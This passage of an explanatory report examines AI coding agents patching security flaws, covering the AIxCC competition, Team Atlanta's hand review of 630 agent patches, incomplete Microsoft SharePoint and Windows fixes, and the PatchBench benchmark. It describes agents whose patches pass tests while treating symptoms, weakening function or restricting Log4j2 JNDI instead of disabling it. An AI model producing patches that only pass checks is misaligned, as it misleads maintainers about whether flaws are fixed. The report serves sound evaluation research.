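Coding agents later faced much the same choice. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) describes a test in which Georgia Tech researchers gave agents 63 flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition in automated bug finding and repair, and then reviewed the patches by hand. For one flaw, a variant of a Log4j2 vulnerability, many of the agents wrote patches that allowed JNDI lookups over certain protocols. These patches all compiled, passed the project's existing tests and stopped the proof of concept, but the reviewers marked them wrong because the correct fix was to disable the JNDI lookup entirely.

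Team Atlanta doesn't say how many agents it meant by "many". It counted 15 patches that used the wrong security strategy across all the flaws. At most ten of those can have been for Log4j2, because it tested ten combinations of agent and model, and each produced one final patch per flaw.

The flaw was probably the one described in *Brick Pony*, the AIxCC organisers' description of a Log4j2 challenge. The organisers recreated Log4Shell and added a switch for JNDI that "should not be 'true' as default". If this is the right challenge, an agent could presumably have fixed the flaw by changing that one default setting. Log4j2's maintainers had no such switch in 2021 and had to add one. The organisers expected the flaw to be easy to recognise because it was famous, but only three teams in the competition scored for finding it and two for patching it.

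The agents' patches closely resemble the first human fix, including in their attempt to limit the protocols. The human fix also turned off lookups in messages by default, which made it stronger, and Team Atlanta doesn't say whether any of the agents' patches did the same. Unlike the human developers, the agents weren't racing against attackers, but they may have had another reason to keep JNDI working. If a patch failed the project's tests, the agent got the error back and had to try again. The contributor who wrote the JNDI lookup in 2013 had supplied tests with it, and if those tests were still in the suite, a patch that disabled the feature could have failed them.

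How bad the agents' patches were depends on which protocols they allowed, and Team Atlanta doesn't list them. A patch that still allowed LDAP, even with limits, would have come close to repeating the error in 2.15.0. A patch that allowed only the "java" protocol might well have kept attackers out. Log4j itself still supports JNDI over that protocol, but only for operators who turn it on, so a patch that left it on would be a worse design than Apache's.

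### How much one famous flaw can show

Apache's final fix and many articles about it had been public for about four years when Team Atlanta ran its test, so the agents could have done well from memory. A reader's comment on *AIxCC curl details*, a post by the maintainer of the download tool curl, suggests that AIxCC's organisers avoided reusing old curl flaws for this reason.

Many of the agents wrote patches that experts rejected, which is more surprising given their prior exposure to the case. A model can fail to write an acceptable patch even when its training data contains the right answer, so testing agents on a case this famous can still reveal bad patches.

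The agents may have made the maintainers' mistake for different reasons. The code of 2.15.0 is also public, as is much of the advice from the few days when people thought restricting JNDI was enough. A model could have reproduced the first fix from memory or worked out the same idea itself, and the patch would look the same either way. One flaw, with one run per agent, is also too little evidence to estimate how often agents restrict a dangerous feature that they should switch off.

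## SharePoint in 2025 and Windows Shell in 2026: fixes bypassed after release

Anyone could compare the source code of one Log4j release with the next, because Apache publishes it. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code of SharePoint or Windows, so customers get only a short advisory and a compiled update, which is hard for people to read. When its fixes for SharePoint failed in 2025 and one for Windows failed in 2026, outside researchers had to work out why without the source code.

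### Two narrow SharePoint fixes

Organisations use SharePoint to store and share documents. The flaws described here affected only customers who ran it on their own servers, not users of Microsoft's cloud version. *Microsoft knew of SharePoint security flaw but failed to effectively patch it* (Pearson, 2025) reports that in May 2025 a researcher from the cybersecurity arm of Viettel, a Vietnamese telecoms company, broke into SharePoint at a hacking contest in Berlin and won $100,000. The researcher called the attack ToolShell. It combined a flaw that let an outsider past the login check with one that let the attacker run code on the server.

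Microsoft released fixes for both SharePoint vulnerabilities on 8 July and replaced them less than two weeks later. *ToolShell*, an analysis by the Russian security company Kaspersky, compares the two sets of fixes.

| What the flaw allowed | Original flaw | Fix of 8 July | Bypass | Second fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting past the login check | CVE-2025-49706 | Refused the page used in the known attack | CVE-2025-53771 | Allows only listed pages |
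| Running code on the server | CVE-2025-49704 | Marked one component as unsafe, after a manual step | CVE-2025-53770 | Repairs the faulty check on incoming data |

Like the fix for the invented document service, the first login fix recognised the known attack by how the request was written, so a trivial change to the request got past it.

The other fix was worse. SharePoint rebuilds program objects from data that users send, and it is supposed to check for dangerous types of object and reject them. That check was faulty, but the July update left it alone and only added code to block the one component the attack had used. Installing the update didn't run this code. An administrator had to run a separate configuration tool manually, a step that Microsoft's guidance for the flaw didn't mention. Kaspersky found the exploit almost identical to one for a SharePoint flaw from 2020, and regards the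 second 2025 fix as an update to the 2020 fix. If that's right, the 2020 and July 2025 updates were both incomplete fixes for the same defect.

Replaying the contest attack would probably not have revealed the problem, because the new login check would have stopped the attack before it reached the second flaw. A tester could have concluded that both fixes worked. To catch the problem, testers would have had to try each flaw separately, on a server updated exactly as a customer would update it. The same applies to AI-written patches for attacks that combine several flaws, because one working fix can hide another that does nothing.

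### Which flaws the attackers used

Attackers were trying to exploit the original flaws as early as 7 July, the day before Microsoft released the first fixes, according to the company's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025). The report names two Chinese state groups and a third group, based in China, that began deploying ransomware on 18 July. China's embassy in Washington told Reuters that the country opposes all cyberattacks.

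Microsoft warned customers about the attacks on 19 July and began releasing emergency updates the next day. The update for the 2016 edition followed a day later. Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025) describes the flaws as "partially addressed by the July Security Update" and says the new updates "fully protect" customers. According to The Hacker News (2025), Microsoft said the new updates contained "more robust protections" than the first ones. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed to Reuters that the first solution hadn't worked.

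Reuters reported about 100 victim organisations over that weekend. By 23 July, news reports based on figures from the Dutch company Eye Security, including Insurance Journal's *Tally of Microsoft Victims Surges to 400 as Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaw* (2025), gave the number of victims as about 400. These were probably computer systems rather than organisations, since Eye Security's fuller count, in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Tops Hit List as 396 SharePoint Systems Compromised Globally*, was 396 systems belonging to at least 145 organisations in 41 countries. The US agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons was reportedly among the victims.

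It is less clear how many of these attacks used the bypasses, because sources disagree. On 20 July CISA added CVE-2025-53770 to its list of exploited flaws, citing evidence of active exploitation. Two days later it corrected its alert, *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities* (2025), to say that attackers were using the original pair and that the bypasses were "not actively exploited". Microsoft's post also names the original pair, but it treats a file that the attackers left behind as a sign that CVE-2025-53770 was exploited. The security company Sophos thought attackers had built exploits that appeared to get past the July fixes. Rapid7's *ToolShell Exploitation Threat Report* says attackers "quickly pivoted to the bypass".

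The captured attack that Kaspersky examined relied on the original flaws, and Kaspersky had to alter it to get past the July fixes. Most likely, therefore, the early attacks hit servers without the July update and some later ones used the bypasses. heise online's *Gaps in Microsoft SharePoint* asked Microsoft to say whether any attack had succeeded against servers updated promptly in July. If one had, even customers who had installed the fixes at once would need to search their servers for intruders. Installing the second update wouldn't be enough, because the attackers had stolen cryptographic keys that could let them back into a patched server, and Microsoft told customers to replace those keys.

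### What the Windows Shell fix left open

Windows Shell is the part of Windows that displays and opens files and folders. In December 2025 the Russian state hacking group APT28 attacked targets in Ukraine and several EU countries with malicious shortcut files. One of the flaws it used, CVE-2026-21510, let a shortcut load code from the attacker's server without triggering SmartScreen, the Windows feature that checks whether a program is trustworthy. The security company Akamai detected the exploit in January 2026, and Microsoft patched the flaw in February.

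The February fix made Windows run the SmartScreen check before it launched the code. This worked, but when Dahan tested it, the victim's computer still logged in to the attacker's server (*A Shortcut to Coercion*, 2026). Windows contacted the server before the check and automatically sent it a hash of the user's password, a scrambled version that an attacker can try to crack or use to log in elsewhere as that user. The user didn't have to click the shortcut, only open the folder containing it.

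The February fix appears to have been complete if it was meant only to stop unverified code from running. But if it was supposed to keep Windows from logging in to unverified servers, it did not stop even the original attack. Preventing those logins is closer to fixing the root cause, because Windows was acting on an address supplied by a stranger before checking whether it could be trusted.

A tester could probably have found this leak by replaying the original exploit unchanged and recording the computer's network connections, which would have shown it contacting the attacker. Checking only for the attacker's code would have missed the leak. Roundcube's failure was different because finding it required a new input. Examiners of AI-written patches should decide in advance which harms to look for, including ones the original vulnerability report doesn't describe.

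Microsoft fixed the leak on 14 April as CVE-2026-32202. On 27 April it corrected the advisory to say that attackers were exploiting the flaw, and CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities the next day. Federal agencies had until 12 May to act, according to NIST's *CVE-2026-32202* (2026). The Hacker News (2026) reported that Microsoft gave no details of the exploitation, so there is no public evidence that APT28 was responsible. Attackers may not have needed a new exploit, because the old shortcut files could still make a computer with the earlier patch send the hash.

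### The released patch as a guide for attackers

Kaspersky and Akamai examined Microsoft's compiled code to find out what the fixes had changed. Akamai used a tool called PatchDiff-AI to produce a detailed account of the root cause. Attackers can do the same, and if a fix is incomplete, they can use the patch to find the remaining gap. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) warns that AI may leave organisations only hours between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation. Microsoft released a record number of fixes, more than 600, in the month of that report, so attackers also have far more patches to read.

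The dates only partly support the common account that the SharePoint attackers learned from a patch. The attempts on 7 July came before Microsoft had released one. Babu reports in *Chinese hackers may have found SharePoint flaws via alert* that Microsoft investigated whether someone had leaked the flaws from a programme that gives security companies early warning. The July fixes may still have guided whoever built the bypasses. In the Windows case, the person known to have found the gap by studying the patch was a defender. These cases are good evidence that a skilled reader can find what a patch missed, but weaker evidence that the attackers learned of these gaps by studying the patches.

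Keeping quiet about a gap in a patch can give the vendor some time to fix it. Akamai left CVE-2026-21510 out of its February write-up of the APT28 attacks because it knew the patch was incomplete. This made sense while Microsoft worked on the second fix, but anyone else could still examine the same update. A SecurityWeek columnist makes a related argument against Broadcom, which gives paying customers security information before the wider open-source audience, and worries that the best-resourced attackers can operate freely during the delay.

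### What outsiders can't check

The compiled code shows what Microsoft changed but not why. Outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft's engineers knew the SharePoint login check was narrow, or whether anyone tried a second version of the attack. They also can't see the test suite, so they don't know whether Microsoft has since added a test for the bypass. Even the basic facts were hard to assemble, and heise online said its staff couldn't form a coherent picture of SharePoint after hours of discussion.

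This also makes the two cases less useful as tests of AI systems. An examiner would normally give the system the vulnerable source code, but only Microsoft can readily do that here. Public tests will therefore rely mostly on open-source flaws, and a system that scores well on those may not do as well on a large private codebase.

Open source is easier to check, since anyone can replay a public attack on the patched version, but failed fixes can go unrecorded there too. *X.js* (2026), a benchmark of flaws in packages for Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, found 94 advisories whose proof of concept still worked on the version listed as patched. Some of these advisories may have given the wrong version number. But the attacks also worked on the latest versions of two packages, one with more than 980,000 weekly downloads and the other with more than 500,000, even though every advisory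 for them listed the latest version as safe.

### Advisories that omit the earlier flaw

Microsoft's *Windows Shell Spoofing Vulnerability* (2026), the April advisory, credits Dahan and classifies the flaw as a failure of a protection mechanism. It doesn't mention CVE-2026-21510 or an incomplete earlier fix. Dahan made the connection public nine days later. Microsoft was more open about SharePoint. It compared the new updates with the old ones by CVE number, although it first described CVE-2025-53770 as a variant of the wrong flaw.

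Such omissions hide failures from counts like Terra's and also make it harder for customers to judge the risk. The April flaw had a severity score of 4.3, compared with 8.8 for the February one, and for its first 13 days the advisory didn't correctly report that attackers were using the flaw. An administrator reading it would have had little reason to hurry without knowing that the flaw remained after a fix for an APT28 exploit.

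Missing links between fixes could also distort AI benchmarks. If an open-source project published a second fix without mentioning the first, a researcher might use the first as the reference patch and give full marks to an AI system that repeated the maintainers' mistake.

Microsoft's SharePoint advisories had other problems in 2026. *US cyber agency warns over forgotten SharePoint flaw* (Scroxton, 2026) reports that Microsoft accidentally left one flaw out of its May bulletin and that attackers were exploiting it by July. Microsoft labelled another flaw, patched in August, as spoofing, which means an attacker could pose as someone or something else. The flaw actually let a logged-in attacker run code, according to *SharePoint Flaw Initially Listed as Spoofing by Microsoft Enables Authenticated RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026), and attackers were using it by late September.

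### Speed and wider testing

Microsoft has a reasonable defence for some of this. Once attackers were breaking into SharePoint servers, each extra day of testing would have left more customers exposed. Microsoft released its first emergency updates within about a day of its public warning, and a CISA official said at the time that the company was responding quickly. When asked about the company's changing descriptions of the flaws, a Microsoft spokesperson said it was prioritising "getting updates out to customers" while correcting inaccuracies. Trend Micro, which ran the Berlin contest, said that "patches will occasionally fail" and that this had happened with SharePoint before.

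Wider testing also takes a lot of effort. The April Windows fix had to work on 31 editions of Windows, from Server 2012 to the newest Windows 11, and a mistake could have disrupted many offices. Microsoft put the February change behind a switch, which let it release the change gradually and restore the old behaviour if something broke. This limits regressions, but any computer with the switch off is still vulnerable to the original attack.

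Time pressure is a weaker excuse for the first SharePoint fixes than for the February Windows fix. Microsoft had almost two months between the contest and the July SharePoint release, and it knows of no attempted attacks before 7 July. The Windows fix was more urgent because APT28 was already using the flaw, but recording network connections during a replay shouldn't have taken long.

A vendor in a hurry can release a narrow patch and tell customers that it is narrow. In July 2025, Microsoft could have told SharePoint administrators that the code-execution fix blocked only one component, and that the block took effect only after they ran the configuration tool.

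## The AI Cyber Challenge: patches that passed every automatic check and were wrong

The US defence research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) from 2023 to August 2025 to encourage fully automatic systems that find and patch flaws in open-source software. The organisers published the scoring rules and researchers later read many of the patches by hand, so the competition is easier to examine than Microsoft's testing of its fixes, which customers couldn't see.

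Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final. The finalists' systems worked for about 143 hours on real C and Java projects in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026, *SoK*). Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. The rules prohibited human interaction with the systems, according to Trail of Bits (2025), a New York security company that competed. The organisers wrote most of the flaws themselves, modelling them on old ones, so that a language model couldn't recall the published fix.

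### What earned points

A patch was worth up to 6 points, and an input that demonstrated a flaw was worth up to 2. Both values fell steadily to half by the deadline. To score, a patch had to compile, fix at least one flaw and pass the functional tests, which could include both the project's own tests and new ones from the organisers.

The AIxCC scoring guide (2025) counted a flaw as fixed only if the patch stopped the crashes from every known input for that flaw, including those found by rival teams and the organisers. A system never saw its rivals' inputs, so they worked as held-out tests. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025) explains that this rewarded fixing the root cause over filtering out one crashing input. The rule was a big improvement on replaying a single proof of concept, but its strength depended on how many inputs the teams happened to find. In the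 guide's worked example, one flaw has five inputs and another has only one.

Inaccurate submissions lowered a team's score on the challenge concerned. If *r* is the share of a team's counted submissions that were accurate, the organisers multiplied its score by

*AM* = 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

A team with half its submissions wrong kept 94% of its points, and a team with three quarters wrong kept 68%. Submitting a doubtful patch was therefore often worthwhile, because it could earn 6 points and would usually lower the team's score only slightly if wrong. Maintainers face a different trade-off, because accepting a wrong patch leaves their users exposed.

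The guide also banned unrealistic patches that merely hide a flaw. Its example is a program that frees the same memory twice, which a system might "fix" by deleting every instruction that frees memory. The organisers promised further review of patches after the round, but Zhang and colleagues say the competition didn't evaluate semantic correctness. The scoring rule tested coverage much better than disruption, for which it relied mostly on the functional tests.

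### Scores and accuracy

The systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They submitted patches in 45 minutes on average and spent about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for such flaws. Zhang and colleagues later put these totals at 25 and 12. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won $4 million with 392.8 points. Trail of Bits came second with 219.4, and Theori, a team of US and South Korean researchers, came third with 210.7.

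These scores are a poor measure of patch quality, because several systems broke down. The systems from Trail of Bits and Theori stopped working partway through the final. Another team, 42-b3yond-6ug, earned 70.1 points for demonstrating flaws but only 14.2 for patches, because of a bug in the software that submitted them. A team member recalls in *Two-year Recap* (2025) that the team added this software very close to the deadline, after the organisers announced their final rules on duplicates.

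The accuracy figures are more useful. Team Atlanta got 31 of its 37 counted patches right, or 83.8%, and Trail of Bits got 19 of 24. Theori got 20 of 63 and Fuzzing Brain 14 of 60, mainly because each submitted bursts of bad patches on one or two challenges. Although the scoring formula was lenient, Theori would have finished second and won $1.5 million more without its accuracy penalty of 16.3 points.

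All 11 patches from Shellphish, another finalist, were correct. Its system fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting the patch. Zhang and colleagues think both the strict filtering and the particular challenges Shellphish patched contributed to this result. The more accurate systems tested each patch on several inputs, fuzzed the patched program or had a language model criticise the patch.

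The handling of variants in shadowsocks, a tool for getting around internet censorship, was encouraging. The organisers had repeated the same memory error in five places within one large function. Three systems patched instances for which they had no crashing input, and some evidently recognised the pattern and fixed all five together. Fixing all five meets Stone's definition of a comprehensive fix, at least within that function.

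### What two reviewers found

Zhang and colleagues also gave the 63 flaws to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, running the Claude 3.7 Sonnet model from early 2025. The agent received the crashing inputs and crash reports, so it only had to write the patches. It could make up to three attempts per flaw, and the researchers ran the whole test three times. They automatically checked whether each patch compiled, stopped the crash and passed the functional tests. Two reviewers then independently read the patches that passed.

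The reviewers judged 20 of the 53 results that passed the automatic checks (37.7%) semantically incorrect and the other 33 correct. The researchers call these results patches, but the numbers match a count of flaws, with a flaw counted as fixed if any of the three runs produced a correct patch. If they counted this way, the share of individual patches that were wrong could have been higher. MultiRetrieval, a simpler patching agent that doesn't analyse root causes, did worse, with 26 of 57 incorrect.

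The equivalent figure for Team Atlanta's competition system is about 16% (6 of 37), but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 16% comes from the competition's scoring, which tested patches on rivals' inputs but may have missed changes in behaviour that a careful reader would notice. It could also include patches that failed for more ordinary reasons, such as not compiling. Members of Team Atlanta also helped write the review and check Claude Code's patches.

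In the review, reading both agents' patches took two person-weeks. By a rough comparison, that time cost far more than the agents' model fees, which came to about $341.

### Ten agents in 2026

Team Atlanta's 2026 test, which included the Log4j2 flaw, used the same 63 flaws. Each of its ten configurations paired an agent program with a language model. The four programs were Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot. The five models were Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex and GPT-5.3 Codex, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Copilot can run models from several companies, so the researchers could try the same model in different programs.

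Each agent started with the source code, a crashing input and the crash log. It ran on its default settings, without special instructions. After each attempt, a script applied the patch, compiled the program, ran the project's existing tests and replayed the crashing input. Agents could make up to three attempts per flaw, and they produced 630 final patches. The researchers reviewed them all by hand and cross-checked 456.

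The best configuration fixed about 45 of the 63 flaws correctly and the weakest about 36, compared with 33 for Claude Code in the 2025 test. The true improvement is probably larger, because the 2025 total combined three runs and each new total came from a single run. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of program, and the clearest improvement was from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Running a model in its own company's program often gave no advantage. For example, Opus 4.6 did slightly better in Copilot than in Claude Code.

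About 20% of the best configuration's patches that passed the automatic checks were still wrong. It produced 45 correct patches, which implies that about 56 passed, compared with 53 in 2025. Judged only by the automatic checks, there was almost no progress, even though the number of correct fixes had risen by more than a third.

Ranking the agents by how many of their patches passed the automatic checks could also have placed the worst one above the best. The lowest figures in the range, about 36 correct patches and a correctness rate of 60% among passing patches, imply that about 60 patches passed, slightly more than for the best configuration. This estimate uses rounded figures and assumes that both low figures belong to the same configuration, as Team Atlanta's wording suggests.

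### The 145 wrong patches

The researchers found 145 semantically incorrect patches, all of them for 34 of the 63 flaws. On average, more than four of the ten configurations produced an incorrect patch for each of those 34.

The table gives Team Atlanta's explanations. The counts add up to 155 because some patches went wrong in more than one way. The last column shows whether each kind of error is mainly a failure of coverage or of disruption, the two measures from Gu and colleagues.

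| What went wrong | Count | Example | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function altered | 55 | Adds a needed check for an empty pointer, but also leaves the function early and skips later work | Disruption |
| Symptom treated | 38 | Resets a pointer to freed memory where the program crashed, not in the shared routine that should have set it | Coverage |
| Guard too weak | 28 | Limits how much memory an input can claim, but sets the limit too high | Coverage |
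| Untrusted value trusted | 15 | Sizes a memory operation by a length that the attacker supplies | Coverage |
| Wrong strategy | 15 | Restricts Log4j2's JNDI lookups when it should disable them | Coverage |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 | A reasonable but imperfect patch | Unclear |

The most common problem was altered function, which the projects' own tests missed every time. Zhang and colleagues give examples from their earlier review that show why. In the image library libavif, one patch stopped a crash but produced the wrong colours along edges, because the calculation for each pixel depended on its neighbours. In Commons Compress, which unpacks archives, a patch rewrote the links inside an archive when it should only have checked where they led. A test would catch either mistake only if it checked those colours or links.

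Microsoft made the mistake of treating the symptom when it blocked one component that attackers had used against SharePoint. In the reset-pointer example, the program no longer crashes on the known route, but any other code that calls the shared routine can still receive the bad pointer. In the earlier review, agents often responded to an infinite loop by adding a fixed limit on the number of iterations without fixing the cause.

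Some of the symptom patches show the gap in the 2010 definitions. For example, an agent doubled the memory set aside for some data, which stopped the program from reading past the end of that memory but made it silently read garbage. If the assertion is only that the program never reads outside its memory, this patch has complete coverage and perhaps no disruption, like the patch that crashed the invented document service.

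The patches with weak guards were closer to correct, because the agents had found the right defect and chosen a sensible kind of repair, as FreeType's developers had in 2014.

The untrusted value was a packet length in Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic. Each packet states its own length, and an attacker can set that number to a false value. The flaw came from relying on the stated length in a memory operation, and many of the agents' patches still relied on it. To fix the flaw, an agent needed to know which of the program's length values were trustworthy, and crash reports don't include that information.

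Of the 155 entries, 96 are mainly failures of coverage and 55 are mainly failures of disruption. The list has no separate category for weakenings. A patch that loosened a security check elsewhere would presumably have counted as altered function, if a reviewer noticed it.

The automatic checks in this test were weaker than the competition's, because the script replayed only the input the agent had already seen. Rival teams' inputs might have exposed some of the 96 coverage failures without any hand review. The 20% figure therefore applies only to fairly basic checks, though such checks remain common. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) later retested the top three competition systems and again found that passing a single proof of concept overstated success.

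### Choosing among several patches

Team Atlanta then tested whether a language model could pick out the correct patches. For each flaw, the researchers took the passing patches from a group of three to ten configurations and gave them to Copilot running GPT-5.3 Codex. They told the model that every patch had passed the automatic tests but might still be incorrect or incomplete, and had it choose one. The reviewers had already graded all the patches, so the researchers could score the model's choices without further review.

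On flaws with at least one wrong patch, the model selected more correct patches than any single agent in the group produced, for almost every group size. In a couple of cases with groups of seven and eight, it tied with the best agent. Across all the flaws, selection consistently matched or beat the best agent in the group. Groups of three gave the best results on average. One trial with eight agents did better by a single patch, but running eight agents costs more than twice as much as running three.

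Team Atlanta's explanation is that a patch that suppresses a crash or adds redundant checks looks worse beside one that fixes the cause cleanly. That seems plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. Even a tie with the best agent is useful, because nobody knows in advance which agent will do best on a new set of flaws.

The selector can't help when every candidate patch is wrong, which is more likely because the agents' errors cluster than it would be if they failed independently. The selector also had to pick a patch each time. A project using one would probably want to let it reject every candidate, and this experiment doesn't show how well a model would do that.

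### One run on planted flaws

Each configuration ran only once because reading the patches took a lot of work. Language models can produce a different patch each time, so another run could easily change an agent's total by a few. Most differences between agent programs were about that size. The improvement since 2025 is more convincing because all ten configurations beat the older result. The models were current in February 2026, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes.

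The flaws may also have been easier to fix than real ones. In *AIxCC curl details*, the curl maintainer describes the flaws planted in curl as straightforward. Three of the six were nearly identical errors in code for network protocols the organisers had invented. Zhang and colleagues found that a single basic patching agent could correctly fix about half of all the flaws planted in the competition. Some of the planted flaws were artificial backdoors marked with the word "flag", which an agent only had to delete. Agents could therefore make more mistakes on real flaws, where the cause is harder to find and the fix may affect more of the program.

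Every flaw also had to cause a crash or trigger one of the testing tools. That rule covers more than memory errors, since the Java tools can detect problems such as reading files outside a permitted folder. But it favours flaws that software can recognise automatically. A flaw like the one in SharePoint's login check, which let the wrong person in, would be harder to include.

Finally, the hand review may also contain errors. The reviewers disagreed about only four of the 145 patches, so removing those four would hardly change the results. But 174 of the 630 patches weren't cross-checked, and a lone reviewer could have accepted a subtly wrong patch, just as the tests did.

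## PatchBench: testing patches on more than one exploit

Team Atlanta had to read 630 patches by hand to learn which were wrong, and few projects could do that for every new model. In September 2026, Shen and colleagues at the University of Maryland released PatchBench, which is meant to catch the same kinds of mistake automatically. It has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects and runs each patched program on many inputs, including harmless ones that the program should handle correctly. The researchers tested 11 agents on it, which cost about $6,500 in model fees.

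Shen and colleagues began with an older benchmark, SEC-bench, which has 300 publicly known flaws in C and C++ programs, each with a sanitizer report and a PoC. SEC-bench accepts a patch if the program compiles and the PoC no longer triggers the sanitizer. Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, passed 97.3% of the tasks. They suspected that agents were remembering published fixes or merely suppressing the crashes, and looked for signs of both.

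### Patches that resemble the published fix

To look for remembered fixes, the researchers needed to measure how similar two patches are, and comparing the raw text doesn't work well. For a flaw in the image library OpenEXR, Codex added the same boundary check as the developers, in the same place and with the same return value. But it also added a comment, worded the error message differently and changed a loop. The researchers devised a score called DiffBLEU that ignores comments and the wording of messages, and treats an added line as different from a deleted one:

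DiffBLEU = 0.3*B* + 0.3*W* + 0.2*S* + 0.2*F*

Each term runs from 0 to 1.

- *B* is the share of short sequences of words and symbols in the agent's patch that also occur in the developers' patch.
- *W* is the same share, but with more weight on programming keywords such as "if" and "while".
- *S* compares the grammatical structure of the code around the two patches, especially branches and loops.
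- *F* compares how values pass from one variable to another in that code.

The researchers counted a patch as memorised if it scored above 0.75. Because *B* and *W* contribute at most 0.6 and *S* and *F* at most 0.4, a patch must match in both its own text and its surroundings to exceed the threshold. They set the threshold using 100 patches that three security researchers had compared with the developers' fixes, and tested it on another 100. There were no false positives, and the reviewers considered only 1.1% of the patches below the threshold substantially similar.

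On SEC-bench, an average of 25% of the agents' patches scored above 0.75, from 22.0% for Codex to 27.7% for Claude Code. The average was 11% when the researchers gave the same models only the vulnerable code and its immediate surroundings, with no way to explore the repository or run anything. They suggest that agents collect more context, which helps the model recall the fix. But agents can also test their work, so more of their patches may have been correct, and correct patches for a simple flaw tend to look alike. Many programmers, for example, would have written the OpenEXR boundary check without seeing the original.

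Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute a patch to memory, because the companies don't publish their training data. Comparing flaws fixed before and after a model's training cutoff would be more informative, and *BenchChecker* (2026) notes that recent security benchmarks have reported only limited effects from the cutoff. *AgenticRepair* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) also found little sign of copying on SEC-bench. None of its agent's 298 patches was identical to the developers' fix, and the average overlap in changed lines was about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. That study used an older model, GPT-5.2, and a simple text comparison that can miss reworded copies, so the two results don't directly conflict. I read the 25% as the share of patches too close to a published fix to be good evidence of skill, not as the share that agents copied.

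### Patching where the program crashed

A sanitizer's report includes a crash trace, the chain of functions that were running when the program failed. On SEC-bench, 81% of the patches from Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol changed a function in that chain. This is often the right place, but the developers had fixed 92 of the flaws outside that chain. For those flaws, 64% of the agent's patches changed a function in the crash trace and still passed.

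A patch at the crash site isn't necessarily wrong, since some flaws can be fixed in more than one place. A guard there can also be a useful stopgap. *CodeMechanic* (2026) describes a tool that adds such guards to protect users quickly until someone writes a permanent repair. The danger is that a benchmark counts the stopgap as a permanent repair, or a maintainer mistakes it for one.

Shen and colleagues illustrate this with CVE-2022-1276, a flaw in mruby, a compact version of the Ruby programming language. OSV's *CVE-2022-1276* (2022) rates its severity 8.4 out of 10 and warns that an attacker might be able to run code. mruby's compiler translates a Ruby program into simple instructions, which the virtual machine then carries out. Both must use the same method for passing arguments, the values that a program hands to a function. The compiler puts each argument in its own slot if there are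 14 or fewer, but passes them as a list if there are 15 or more.

For one kind of assignment, the compiler has two arguments left to add when it decides whether to pack the arguments into a list, so it should pack them once it has 13. One line of the code allowed for this, but a later check used 14 as the threshold, so the compiler didn't pack the arguments when it had exactly 13. The last two brought the total to 15, which the virtual machine handles as a list. It therefore treated an ordinary value as the list's location and read memory that it shouldn't have.

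The maintainers corrected the compiler. They noted in the change to *codegen.c* that it must pack at 13 too because two extra arguments are coming. The agent saw a crash report that pointed to the virtual machine, and added a check there that the value was a list.

This stopped the PoC but did not fix the flaw. The agent added no check to several other virtual machine routines that read arguments, so a similar assignment to another type of object still caused the bad read. The compiler also still packed arguments incorrectly. If the first argument was a list, it passed the agent's check, and the virtual machine treated the list's contents as the full set of arguments. The program then produced a wrong answer without crashing.

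### Building harder tasks

PatchBench uses flaws whose cause an agent can't find just by following the crash trace. Shen and colleagues took them from ARVO, a public collection of reproducible flaws in open-source C and C++ projects. For each one, they ran the PoC and recorded two sets of functions. *P* holds the functions that were running when the program first reached the code that the developers later fixed, and *Q* holds those running when it crashed. The overlap between them is

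ρ = |*P* ∩ *Q*| / |*P* ∪ *Q*|

The ratio ρ is the number of functions in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If each set has six functions and they share four, ρ is 4/8, or one half. The researchers kept a flaw only if the developers' fix lay outside the crash trace and ρ was at most one half.

The researchers then transplanted each flaw into newer code. They reversed the developers' fix to create a change that puts the flaw back, and searched for the newest version of the project in which that change worked. For it to work, the program had to compile, the PoC had to cause the same error as before, and the original fix had to prevent that error.

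A remembered fix could still have worked at this point, so the researchers also rewrote the code around the flaw without changing what it did. Automatic tools renamed variables, restructured loops, reordered some code and inserted confusing but harmless elements. Another tool made larger changes, such as moving a condition into a new function. The researchers repaired any rewrites that broke the program.

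Next, they made a reference patch for each task by hand, starting from the developers' fix. If that fix didn't address the root cause, they dropped the task. For example, ARVO's listed fix for a memory overflow in the graphics library Skia only changed the format of the fuzzer's input, so the old PoC stopped working but the flaw remained. More often, the developers' commit fixed the flaw but included unrelated changes, which the researchers removed. If they identified each root cause correctly, an AI system won't get full marks for repeating a failed human fix.

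Finally, they kept only tasks with a working fuzzer and a set of project tests that they could run.

On the finished benchmark, DiffBLEU flagged 0.0%, 1.4% and 0.9% of the patches from the three agents whose SEC-bench patches the researchers had checked for memorisation. Memory may still have helped, because the renamed variables would lower the score of even a remembered fix, and a model that recalled the cause of a flaw could write a new patch to suit the rewritten code. About 40% of the patches scored zero because they changed none of the places that the reference patch changed.

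### Crashing and harmless inputs

Shen and colleagues needed more inputs than the original PoC to test a patch properly, so for each task they ran two fuzzers on the vulnerable program for ten minutes each. One started from the PoC and explored paths close to it, while the other explored the program more widely. The targeted fuzzer found a median of 33 new variants per flaw, compared with 4 for the general one. A benchmark that used only general fuzzing could therefore miss most of the inputs that expose an incomplete fix.

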